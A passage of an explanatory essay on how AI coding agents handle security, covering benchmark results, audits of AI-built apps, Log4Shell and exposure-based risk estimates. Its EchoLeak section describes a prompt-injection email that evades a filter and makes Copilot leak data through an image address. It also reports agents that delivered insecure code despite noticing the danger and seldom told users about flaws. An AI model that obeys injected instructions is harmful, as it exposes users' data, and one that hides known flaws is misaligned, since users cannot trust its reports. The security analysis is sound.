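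Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a by-product of writing it well, without anticipating how it will be deployed. These examples fit that conclusion. A loop should stop at the end of its list no matter who uses the program, but whether a server should send a file depends on who requests it. An agent can't tell who should have access by looking only at the function it is writing.

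Some models did guard against an attack in a task that involved running a system command. Claude Fable 5 passed each part of the command separately and explained that "stored fields cannot inject commands", so it had considered an attack without being prompted. Three other models used the same safe method. However, this attack has a standard remedy, which a model may apply out of habit. The researchers also didn't vary the information about deployment, so their conclusion about anticipation is an interpretation they didn't test directly.

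### An importer that survived accidents

One LSCBench task closely resembles the document importer. The agent had to write the part of a Java application that imports settings from a zip archive. The settings are in YAML, a text format. The program had to parse each entry, but the task description did not specify how. A YAML entry can carry a tag that names a type of Java object. The default loader in the library the agents used creates whatever object the tag names, so someone who writes the archive can make the server create an object that writes files.

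Kimi-K3 read 11 other files for context and wrote 207 lines of code. It wrote its own test with 27 checks and found that importing a corrupt archive produced no settings but still reported success. It switched to another way of reading zip files so that the import would fail, as the description required, and extended its test to 33 checks, all of which passed.

The program also passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. In three, an archive created a file on the server, and in the fourth, an archive made the server contact a machine the testers controlled. Kimi-K3 had handled malformed input but missed these attacks, because the archives were valid zip files containing valid YAML.

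Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader, which rejects such tags, and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's program didn't compile. A user comparing the five working importers on ordinary archives would have had no reason to prefer the two secure ones.

More work didn't generally make the software more secure. Across the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps. Kimi-K3's 33 checks made its importer more reliable, but none used a malicious archive.

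### Adding a reminder about security

Agents might leave out protections because they don't know how to build them, or because the request doesn't ask for them. Wu and colleagues tested this by repeating all 450 tasks with four of the models and adding one sentence to each description. The added sentence asked for a program that met the functional requirements and was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

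| Model | Working and secure, original request | With the reminder | Change in share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 21.5 points, so in many tasks it could build the protection but did so only when the user mentioned security. For three of the four models, the sentence about security barely reduced the share of working programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, while its share of working programs fell by 3.2 points.

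The reminder helped most where a standard technique exists. For the three models that improved, the secure share for deserialisation, path handling and memory safety reached about 50 percent. The shares for request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. A general request for security evidently didn't lead the agents to work out which data the program should withhold or which addresses it should refuse to visit. The reminder also contained nothing about who would use the program, which often decides those questions.

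An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, suggests that even a more specific hint may not be enough. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, first appeared in December 2025 and introduced the benchmark, which uses 186 feature requests in Python projects. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0 percent of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. The feature descriptions omit security, but the agents' standard instructions included a light reminder about it, so these scores don't measure how agents perform when security is never mentioned.

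The researchers then told this agent which type of weakness to avoid in each task. The share of secure programs rose to 15.1 percent, while the share of working programs fell to 55.4 percent. In another version, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list. It chose about seven per task, though usually only one applied, and missed at least a third of the correct ones. Compared with its original results, this raised the share of secure programs to 14.5 percent but cut the share of working programs to 50.0 percent.

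The two benchmarks don't establish that newer models are better at acting on security advice, though they may be. The tasks differ, and Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding a hint to requests that already had a reminder, whereas the LSCBench comparison starts from requests without a reminder.

A security requirement can seem to have little to do with the feature the user wants. In one SusVibes task, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. Its version worked but returned immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could use the response time to find out which usernames exist. Testing whether the right password works would not reveal this flaw. A secure version does extra work for accounts without a usable password so that every response takes about the same time.

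### Flaws in apps that are already public

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng examined apps already online to find out how many real apps contain flaws, which benchmarks built around known traps can't show. They used traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in public code to find 9,041 apps in which AI had made at least 90 percent of the changes and written at least 90 percent of the lines. Of the 8,695 web apps among them, 984 were publicly reachable, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200.

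The audit had several stages:

1. Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, examined every app and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates with AI help and dropped flaws that an agent had not introduced, leaving 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live app. This left 1,287.
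4. Two of the researchers examined each remaining case, and kept it only if both considered it exploitable.

The final count was 1,186 flaws, about two-thirds of which the researchers rated high or critical. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0 percent) had at least one flaw. Access control problems were the most common, affecting 64.0 percent of the apps. They also affected Moltbook and many Lovable projects. In one case, a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information and had another flaw that let an attacker take full control of the server.

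Human review reduces the number of nonexistent flaws that AI auditors report, but the auditors can also miss real ones. To check for missed flaws, two outside specialists audited 20 apps without seeing the main audit's results, and they found nothing it had missed. With only 20 apps, the miss rate could still be as high as 15 percent. Claude Code was also one of the auditors of apps it had built, so it may have overlooked some flaws both when building and when auditing.

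More importantly, the study has no matching sample of apps written by people. Many small sites by human beginners might fail the same audit, so the 91.0 percent is good evidence about the condition of these apps but doesn't show how much the agents worsened it. The sample also contains only open-source apps on GitHub, which may differ from private ones.

#### Three kinds of cause

Deng and colleagues read the code, its comments and its history to work out how each flaw arose. They sorted the causes into three classes:

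- *Memory defects* (160 flaws) occur when the agent loses track of a requirement as the project changes. In one app, the agent added a check for access keys to new parts of the program but left 11 older functions unprotected. In another, a comment said to add password checking later, and the app went online without it.
- *Objective defects* (274 flaws) occur when getting something to work takes priority over security. One agent disguised secret login tokens with a simple encoding that anyone can reverse, and called this suitable for a demonstration. Another dealt with a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.
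- *Knowledge defects* (752 flaws) occur when the agent or the user doesn't recognise a security requirement. The largest group, with 658 flaws, consists of rules that the user never stated, such as storing passwords safely or checking permissions on the server.

That group makes up 55.5 percent of all the flaws, which agrees with LSCBench's finding that agents often omit unstated protections. The researchers attribute 174 flaws to a different cause, designing the app for a demonstration. In some of these cases, the agent wrote down an assumption about how people would use the app, and the assumption was wrong by the time the app was public. Because the researchers worked mainly from the finished code, they can't always tell whether the agent chose to build only for a demonstration or the user had asked for that.

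### What happens when the prompt changes

Deng and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, given to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model. Each of the other versions changed one thing. With three runs per flaw, each version had 210 runs:

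| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54 | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 25 | 11.9% |
| "Write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| "Review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

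Asking for an app that was ready for production prevented more than half of the returns. General encouragement to do good work is unlikely to explain this, since asking for well-structured code made little difference. That version had six fewer returns, but the difference could easily be chance, because identical runs gave different results for about a fifth of the combinations of flaw and version.

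The production request was most effective against flaws involving rules the user had not stated. These reappeared in 16 of 66 baseline runs but in only 4 of 66 with the request. Flaws from demonstration shortcuts fell from 13 of 42 runs to 5. Perhaps the request led the agent to treat the app as one that real people would use, and to drop the assumptions that had made the shortcuts seem acceptable.

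A simpler explanation is that the agent may have treated the phrase as an indirect reminder about security, because requests for production software usually come with security expectations. The version with explicit security instructions had almost the same result overall and exactly the same result for demonstration shortcuts. "Production" also doesn't specify who can reach the app, since it covers both a payroll program for three accountants and a public upload page. The experiment shows that a few words about the intended standard can change what an agent builds, but it doesn't show that the agent adjusts its work to the app's exposure.

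The detailed request had the opposite effect. From the records of these runs, Deng and colleagues found that the agent followed technical instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. LSCBench's descriptions are also detailed, at about 250 lines when the agent fills in a single function. Experts who examined failures on the benchmark found that Kimi-K3 tended to do only what the description spelled out. This may be one reason most working programs in LSCBench had the flaw, while the baseline runs in Deng's study reintroduced it only about a quarter of the time. LSCBench also favours difficult flaws, whereas an agent had introduced each of the 70 flaws in Deng's study at least once, perhaps by bad luck.

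In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the danger but still delivered the insecure version, often with a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw.

### Taking the standard from nearby code

When a request doesn't mention security, agents may follow the standard set by the existing code. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on copied flaws, insecure examples did harm, but secure ones also helped. When agents built a new web application beside secure ones, the share of results that were both correct and secure was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than when they built it alone, even though the new application didn't depend on the others.

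In the C and C++ projects, where the effect was strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91.0 percent of attempts when similar code was secure and in 42.0 percent when it was insecure. With a general instruction to follow good security practice, these figures rose to 100 and 68.0 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than the models in LSCBench, also did worse with insecure examples.

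The agents seem to have copied particular practices from the insecure code nearby, rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbouring applications had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, the results changed little. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, the agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this one agrees with the experiment, in which only the surrounding code changed.

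Telling agents to match the project's style made them copy more, while telling them to be careful reduced their use of good examples as well as bad ones. The agents rarely told the user about security flaws in their code. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message for 11.8 percent of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

This could cause trouble when a program's exposure changes. Suppose the office importer doesn't check file names because its first developer expected archives only from colleagues. The owner then asks an agent to add a public upload page in the same style. The agent may copy the old unpacking code, written for twenty people, into a page that anyone can reach. Sun and colleagues didn't test such a change of audience, but their results suggest an agent would copy code this way.

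### Changing only the stated exposure

None of these five studies kept the request the same and changed only the information about who could reach the program. Comparing results across the studies can't isolate the effect of that information, because too much else differs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of 142 studies by Jha, Anand and colleagues, found that studies in this field differ in their terms, assumptions about attackers and evaluation methods.

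A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent the same request for an importer in four versions:

- The request has no information about exposure.
- The owner will use the importer only on archives she made herself.
- Anyone on the internet will be able to upload an archive.
- The request has no information about exposure but includes a general reminder about security.

Running the same hidden attacks on each version of the importer would then show which protections it contained. If the public version were more secure than the private one, the agent would be responding to exposure. If the word "internet" had merely acted as another request for security, the public version should gain much the same protections as the version with the reminder, so comparing the two would help show whether this had happened. If the agent had considered who would be sending archives, it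 should also add protections that matter particularly with strangers, such as limits on uploads and rules about who can see which documents.

The private version would be just as informative. An agent might reasonably leave out a login there, but the importer should still handle an interrupted copy or a badly named file. If telling the agent that the importer was private also made its code worse at handling such accidents, users who accurately described their tools as private would get less reliable software.

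## Why internal tools still meet hostile input

When a user tells an agent that a tool is private, she is usually describing what she intends, and she may be wrong about who can connect. Even if strangers can't connect, the tool may still receive files and text they made. But privacy does greatly reduce the amount of hostile input.

### What a private setting removes

Suppose the office importer runs on a server that accepts connections only from the office network. Scanners on the internet can't reach it, so it receives none of the constant traffic that network telescopes record. Someone who knows that agents often omit a certain check might search thousands of apps for that flaw, but they couldn't include the importer in the search.

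The people who can upload archives are also no longer anonymous. Most employees have no wish to attack the server, and because it can record who sent what, an employee who uploads a malicious archive risks dismissal and prosecution.

An outsider looking for flaws in an internal tool also gets little feedback. Wiz's researchers could send Moltbook a request, read the error message and send a better request. Someone who emails a crafted archive to the office doesn't learn whether anyone uploaded it, what the importer did with it or where its code is stored. She is unlikely to find a flaw unique to that importer. A flaw that agents repeat is easier to exploit, because she can send an archive that worked on other importers and hope that an agent wrote this one the same way.

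As an invented example, if the team uploads 30 archives from outside each working day and one in 100,000 would trigger the importer's flaw, the chance of receiving at least one such archive in a year of 250 working days is about 7 percent, compared with 97 percent for the public upload page in the earlier example. Over five years, the team's chance rises to about 31 percent. It could rise much faster if a criminal took over a customer's mail account and sent several archives in a week.

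### How outside data gets in

#### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write logs, which are records of errors and other events. A flaw in it, called Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the flaw potentially the most severe vulnerability in years, according to Verdict's *log4j cybersecurity vulnerability*.

The flaw came from a convenience for programmers. Before writing a message to the log, Log4j looked for expressions in a special notation and replaced each one with the value it stood for, such as the version of Java in use. One kind of expression made Log4j fetch the value from another computer, and Log4j obeyed it even in text that a stranger had typed. An attack on an internal program could go like this:

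1. An outsider places an order on a public website and types an expression into the box for delivery instructions. The expression contains the address of a server she controls.
2. The website saves her text with the order. It doesn't use Log4j, so nothing happens yet.
3. That night, an internal program reads the day's orders to plan deliveries. Nobody outside the company can connect to this program.
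4. The program can't make sense of her instructions and uses Log4j to record them as an error.
5. Log4j finds the expression and contacts her server, whose reply makes the program run code that she has chosen.

Her code now runs inside the company's network, although she never connected to the internal program. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not have stopped her, because the program connected to her server. Blocking outgoing connections could have stopped the last step. The order form would also have passed any functional check, since delivery instructions may contain any text.

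The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up by the US Department of Homeland Security to investigate major incidents, noted that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems. Owners had to find out which of their programs contained it. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers exploited the Log4j flaw less than experts had predicted, though the board expected it to persist for years or decades. These findings suggest that many systems open to such an attack will never be attacked, but they concern systems in general and don't show how often attackers reached internal ones.

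#### An assistant that reads email

An AI assistant that reads a company's email can give outsiders a similar route. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email them. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee so that Microsoft's filter doesn't recognise them. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions to put sensitive information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to display the image, it sends the address, including the sensitive information, to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click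 on anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstration rather than a known theft. The problem behind it is harder to remove than the one in Log4j, where the developers could delete the feature that looked for expressions in messages. A language model receives its user's question and the stranger's email both as text, and has no fully reliable way to treat one as instructions and the other only as information. A company can limit what the assistant reads and where it can send data, but an assistant that can't read outside email is less useful.

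#### Archives from customers

The office importer has the same weakness in a simpler form. Suppose a criminal takes over a customer's email account and replies to a real conversation about an unpaid bill, attaching an archive of "corrected invoices". A team member recognises the customer's name, saves the archive and uploads it, using the tool exactly as its owner intended. The importer checks that she belongs to the team, unpacks the archive and overwrites `start.py`.

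Fixing that flaw would still leave other ways for hostile input to get in. The importer uses file names as document titles and stores them in its database. A customer can put a script in a file name, and if the search page doesn't treat titles as plain text, the script runs in the browser of the next employee who finds the document. It can then do whatever the importer allows her to do. If the owner later adds an AI assistant that summarises the documents, the text inside them can also carry instructions to the assistant. The owner may assume that everything in an internal database came from colleagues.

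### People and machines inside the network

Colleagues can send hostile input too. An employee might change the number in a document's web address out of curiosity and find another team's contracts. Someone about to join a competitor might copy the customer list. Mistakes can also cause damage, as when the homemade backup script's archive overwrote the program file.

The importer can't distinguish an employee from a thief using that employee's password. The risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one is about 18 percent with 20 accounts and almost 100 percent with 1,000. Restricting logins to employees therefore protects a large company less than a small office. If every employee can see every document, a thief needs only one password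 to read them all.

#### Web pages that reach the user's own machine

A program can be open to attack even if it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Suppose the agent gives the laptop importer an upload page that the owner opens in her browser at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. Other computers can't connect to the page, but her browser runs on the same computer and also runs code from the websites she visits.

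A malicious website can use this with a script that makes the browser send an archive to the importer's `localhost` address. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's reply, but they may still send the request. The upload comes from the owner's own machine, as it does when she uses the importer herself, and the importer unpacks the archive. This attack is a form of *cross-site request forgery*. The importer can prevent it by requiring a secret value that only its own page contains, but the owner won't discover that this protection is missing by testing the importer with her own files.

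In July 2019 the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that Zoom had this kind of problem on Macs. Zoom ran a small web server on each user's computer, and any website the user visited could send it a request that joined her to a video call, possibly with her camera on. The server stayed on the computer after the user removed Zoom.

Browsers have since made such attacks harder. In late 2025, for example, Google's Chrome began asking users for permission before letting public websites contact their own computer or local network. This protects the importer only if the owner's browser has the feature and she refuses the request.

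#### Zero trust

Many security specialists have stopped treating the inside of a network as safe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out this approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). Under this approach, a system shouldn't trust users or devices merely because they are in a particular building or on a particular network. An organisation should assume that an attacker may already be inside. It should judge each access request by who is asking, which device they are using and what they need, and grant no more access than the task requires.

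Each employee in the office would therefore have to log in to the importer, even on the company network, and would see only the documents she needed for her work. A thief with one password would get only one person's documents, and perhaps not even those if the importer also blocked unfamiliar devices.

Zero trust is a rule for granting access, not an estimate of how often attacks occur. It is consistent with colleagues being far less likely to attack than strangers, so it doesn't imply that an internal tool is as exposed as a public one, although some people read it that way. Firewalls are still useful under zero trust because keeping scanners out reduces the number of attempts. The system can also use network location as evidence when deciding on a request, as long as it doesn't decide on location alone.

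Zero trust also offers little protection against the customer's archive. Access controls would rightly let the employee upload it, because she is who she claims to be, uses her own computer and has good reason to import invoices. Preventing the damage would require checking the archive itself or limiting what the importer can overwrite.

### Tools that are not private after all

#### Red Access's search

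In May 2026, Red Access reported roughly 380,000 public apps and other web assets from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, which let users host apps on the companies' own domains. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. They believed thousands more apps were on domains that users had bought, which this search would miss.

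News reports disagree about how many of the apps held sensitive data. Axios reported that about 5,000 assets held sensitive corporate data, and Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* repeated this figure. But The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which presents Red Access's own report, says that about 5,000 assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data.

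WIRED's figures support the lower number. According to PPC Land, WIRED reported more than 5,000 apps with almost no security, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes WIRED's estimate of around 40 percent, which also comes to about 2,000. Red Access most likely found about 5,000 apparently corporate apps, of which about 2,000 seemed to hold sensitive data.

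Even the lower number is uncertain. WIRED could not confirm that the data in the apps it viewed was real, and Base44's parent company, Wix, objected that anyone could easily fabricate such apps. Red Access replied that the apparent owners of a few dozen apps had confirmed the exposure when it contacted them. That is some evidence, but it comes from the company that made the claim and covers a small fraction of the apps.

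Many of the apps resembled internal tools. Axios verified that several were accessible, including one listing the ships a company expected at various ports and another with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. A hospital's app contained work assignments with doctors' personal details. Red Access said that a small number of apps would also have let a visitor become an administrator and, in some cases, remove the other administrators.

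#### Claroc's search

In November 2026 Claroc, a company that specialises in the security of AI-built apps, published a study of apps made with Grok Build. Infobae's *Más de 35.000 aplicaciones creadas con Grok quedaron abiertas a cualquiera* (2026) reports that Claroc tested 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 active apps. Of these, 35,578 (94.7 percent) opened without a login, and the other 1,993 denied access.

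Most of the open apps were games, calculators and similar things that their makers may have meant to be public. About one in ten contained personal or internal business information, and Claroc rated the severity of the material in about 2 percent of the open apps as high or critical. Some reports also give an estimate of 650 to 800 apps. *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026), a Russian news article, applies that estimate to the one-in-ten group. But a tenth of the open apps would be about 3,560, and 2 percent would be about 710, so the estimate almost certainly refers to the apps rated high or critical.

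The sensitive apps included a hospital group's roster of more than 3,500 employees. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports that they also included a timesheet whose code gave every visitor the passwords for 18 accounts, some of them administrators'. Anyone who found these passwords could have logged in as an employee, so the login didn't keep strangers out. Another 24 open apps came from staff at X and SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, 26 of the other organisations that Claroc identified had more than 1,000 employees. Evidently, even organisations with a security department don't always review every app their employees publish.

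Claroc found the addresses in databases of DNS lookups, so the random words in each address did not keep it hidden. This method may have affected the 94.7 percent figure. An app gets into such a database when somebody looks up its address, so an app that many people open is more likely to appear than one that only its maker opens. The sample may therefore contain too many shared apps, and it leaves out apps that users never published.

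An app that opens without a login may still reject changes from strangers. Claroc tested this on two apps it had built itself. TechRadar reports that in one, a visitor who had not logged in could alter a shared contact database. The other had a login but accepted anyone with a Google account. ID.nl's *Meer dan 35.000 met Grok gemaakte apps open op internet* reports that such a visitor could view, change and delete data. Claroc didn't try to change data in other people's apps, so nobody knows how many had the same flaws. The second app shows that an owner can see a login page and wrongly conclude that only her team can get in, when the app never checks whether the person logging in is on the team.

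#### What default settings do

Claroc and the company behind Grok disagreed about whether the apps were private by default. A representative of Cursor, a coding-tools company that SpaceX bought in 2026, said Grok Build apps stay private until their creators choose to share them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*. Claroc said that when it published an app from its test account, the "Anyone with the link" option was already selected.

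Both statements can be true. A new app may be visible only to its creator until she presses "Publish", and then default to the open setting. An employee who wants to send a tool to three colleagues has to publish it, and she may reasonably take "Anyone with the link" to mean the people she sends the link to, rather than everyone on the internet.

SpaceXSI added that publishing takes several steps, including accepting a legal notice. Claroc replied that the creators of all 35,578 open apps had gone through those steps. The steps evidently didn't prevent the exposure of sensitive data, though many of these creators may have understood the notice and wanted a public app.

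It is unclear how much of the exposure the default caused. SpaceXSI said its employees' accounts were set to "Only you" by default, yet Claroc found the 24 staff apps open. If SpaceXSI is right, those employees must have changed the setting, perhaps because inviting people one by one was inconvenient. Nobody has published the number of staff apps that stayed private, so we can't tell from these cases how well the stricter default worked. A better test would give similar users different defaults and compare how many of their sensitive apps ended up open.

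The same dispute arose over Red Access's findings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that people should expect public apps to be accessible and that users could change the setting with a single click. That doesn't help users who don't know they need to change it. PPC Land compares the situation to an earlier series of leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service, which many security specialists blamed on confusing settings as well as users' mistakes. Claroc proposed making private access the default and warning users when an app has a database but no login.

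#### Changes after delivery

A private tool may also become public after the agent finishes it. A manager wants to use the importer from home, so an administrator opens it to the internet. A developer creates a temporary public address to show it to a customer and forgets to remove it. The company gives its suppliers accounts, or buys another firm and joins the two networks. None of these changes requires editing the importer or rerunning its tests, and the person who makes the change may not know what the importer's author assumed.

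Small chances of this kind add up. If an internal tool has a 5 percent chance of becoming public in any year, it has about a 23 percent chance of becoming public within five years. The 5 percent rate is again invented, but Deng and colleagues found outdated assumptions in public apps, which suggests that such changes do happen.

### What "internal" still means

An internal tool is likely to receive hostile input less often than a public one, if it really is internal. Suppose the office importer's owner is 90 percent sure that strangers can't reach it. With the figures from the earlier examples, the chance that an archive triggers the flaw within a year is 7 percent if she is right and 97 percent if she is wrong. The overall chance is about 16 percent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that she is wrong. If she checks and becomes 99 percent sure, the chance falls to about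 8 percent without any change to the code.

She can check most of the relevant facts herself, or ask whoever runs the server to do so:

| What the owner believes | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Strangers can't open the importer | Try its page and its upload address from a phone that is off the office network and logged out |
| Only the team can log in | Try an unrelated account, such as a personal Google account |
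| The archives come from colleagues | Find out who made last month's archives |
| The server can't contact outsiders | Try to reach an outside address from the server |
| Nobody will make the importer public | Find out who can change its sharing and network settings |

The third check will probably show that many of the archives came from customers and suppliers. The importer may still be internal in the sense that only the team can use it, but some of its input comes from outside.

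## How exposure should decide which inputs count

Calling the office importer "internal" doesn't settle what it should survive, because customers make many of its archives. Someone still has to estimate how often harmful input of a given kind will arrive, how much damage it would do and what it would cost to handle. A class of input belongs in the perturbation set if

*n* × *h* > *c*,

where

- *n* is the expected number of inputs of that class that will reach the artifact during its life and do harm if nothing stops them;
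- *h* is the average harm each would do, to the owner or anyone else;
- *c* is the cost of handling the class, which includes building and maintaining the protection and any legitimate input it wrongly refuses.

Exposure mainly affects *n*, so the boundary moves with exposure, consistent with the thesis. A change in harm or cost can also move it.

Judges have long used a similar rule for accidents. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Wartime traffic had crowded the harbour, and Hand thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours. The absence would have been easier to excuse in a quiet harbour.

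### Estimating the three quantities

The number of harmful arrivals, *n*, which the arrival formula gives as λ*qt*, is the hardest to estimate. The owner knows roughly how long she will use the importer, and she can count the archives that other people send. But nobody has measured what share of those archives would trigger a flaw like the importer's, so her estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

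Harm is easier to estimate. The owner can list what an attacker who took over the importer could read, change or delete, and work out what repairs would cost. She has to include harm to other people, because otherwise an owner with nothing to lose would owe her customers no protection. An agent can see which files the importer has permission to change, but it usually can't tell what they are worth.

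Cost is the best known of the three, because the agent can write the protection and see how much code and testing it takes.

Rough estimates are often enough, because precision matters only when the expected loss is close to the cost. If the expected loss is a thousand times the cost, the estimate of *n* can be a hundred times too high without changing the answer.

The rule needs two corrections when it is applied to attacks. First, once an attacker controls the importer, a second crafted archive may do no further damage, so multiplying the number of arrivals by the full harm of one can greatly overstate the loss. Second, each new protection changes the value of the next, because it removes some attacks and may lead attackers to try others. The owner should therefore compare the cost of each protection with the loss that remains once the earlier ones are in place.

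Whoever judges the agent should use estimates that a competent developer could have made when the agent delivered the work. Neither a breach nor a year without one proves whether the agent judged the risk well.

### Four settings and five kinds of input

In the table below, a team tool handles only files that colleagues made. The office importer is an internal tool, but it reads customers' archives, which come from outside.

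| Setting | Accidental malformed input | Overload | Well-formed but unauthorised requests | Known attack patterns | Attacks tailored to the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-person script | In | The owner's own large files | Out, unless it opens a local web page | In if protection is nearly free | Out |
| Team tool | In | Busy days | In | In if protection is cheap | Out |
| Internal tool fed with outside data | In | Busy days and oversized files | In | In | Out, unless one success would be very costly |
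| Public service | In | In, except floods that only the host can stop | In | In | In, up to the effort the target is likely to attract |

*Accidental malformed input* counts at every level of exposure because it doesn't depend on strangers. The script's owner will sooner or later open a half-finished download. A team of twenty will produce more damaged files, customers will send archives from programs the developer has never heard of, and the public will send all of these. Handling such files takes little work, since the importer only has to stop with a clear message and leave existing documents alone.

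*Overload* depends on how many people use the artifact and whether any of them want to exhaust it. The script should detect when an archive won't fit on the disk, but nobody can flood it with requests. The team tool has to handle everyone uploading files at the end of the month. A tool that accepts outside data also needs a limit on unpacked size, because a customer's small archive may unpack to an enormous one. A public service must also limit how often each visitor can upload. If a flood fills the connection before any request reaches the program, only the hosting company can help.

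*Unauthorised requests* are a risk only when someone other than the owner can make requests. The owner of a script can already read all her own files, so a permission check would protect nothing, unless the script has a local web page that other sites can reach through her browser. In the team tool, a colleague could open someone else's document by changing the number in its address, and checking permissions takes little work compared with the harm a leaked contract could do. The check matters more if the documents belong to customers. On a public service, strangers can make these requests to thousands of apps at once.

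*Known attack patterns* include file names that lead outside the folder. The script and the team tool will rarely receive them, so only protections that take little work are worth adding. Criminals can regularly reach the office importer through customers' archives, and attackers can try the same pattern on every public upload page they find.

*Tailored attacks* take effort. Few people would study one person's script to attack it, and a colleague who attacked the team tool would risk her job. An outsider who sends archives to an internal tool learns little from each attempt, so a tailored attack is worth guarding against only if one success would do severe damage. An attacker can try repeatedly on a public service, so the set of inputs that count should include the attacks she could find with as much work as she would be willing to do for that target.

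### The importer in numbers

The following figures are invented. They concern archives that would overwrite `start.py`, and each importer is in use for five years.

- *One-person script*: The owner imports 100 archives a year that other people made, and one in 100,000 is harmful.
- *Team tool*: Each of 20 accounts has a 1 percent chance of theft each year, which gives one theft in five years on average. One thief in 50 uploads a crafted archive.
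- *Internal tool fed with outside data*: The team uploads 30 outside archives each working day, and one in 100,000 is harmful.
- *Public service*: The upload page receives 100 hostile requests a day, and one in 10,000 triggers the flaw.

A takeover costs $5,000 on the laptop and $20,000 on each server. The last column counts only the first success, so it multiplies the harm by the probability of at least one harmful archive.

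| Setting | *n* | *h* | *n* × *h* | Loss from first success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-person script | 0.005 | $5,000 | $25 | $25 |
| Team tool | 0.02 | $20,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Internal tool fed with outside data | 0.375 | $20,000 | $7,500 | $6,250 |
| Public service | 18.25 | $20,000 | $365,000 | $20,000 |

Suppose that checking where each file would land costs $10. The crafted archive then belongs in the set for all four settings. It would not belong there for an owner who imported only archives she had made herself. If one in ten million of those had a dangerous name by accident, her expected loss from 500 archives would be 25 cents, far less than the cost of the check. With these figures, the crafted archive belongs in the set once the owner starts importing other people's archives, well before she puts anything online.

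The result for the script depends heavily on how common harmful archives are. If they are ten times rarer, the script's expected loss falls to $2.50, which is less than the check costs, while the other three results stay the same. But an agent that uses Python's ready-made function for zip files gets the check with almost no extra work, which is a better reason to include it than a guess about strangers' archives.

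#### A more expensive protection

Unpacking each archive in an isolated environment, with no access to the rest of the machine, might cost $1,000 over five years. The $10 check already stops most of these archives. If one in twenty still gets through, perhaps because of an undiscovered fault in the unpacking library, the remaining expected losses are about $1 for the script, $20 for the team tool, $370 for the internal tool fed with outside data and $12,000 for the public service. Isolation is then worth its cost only for the public service. Without the check, the losses in the table would justify it for the internal tool too.

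#### High harm with little exposure

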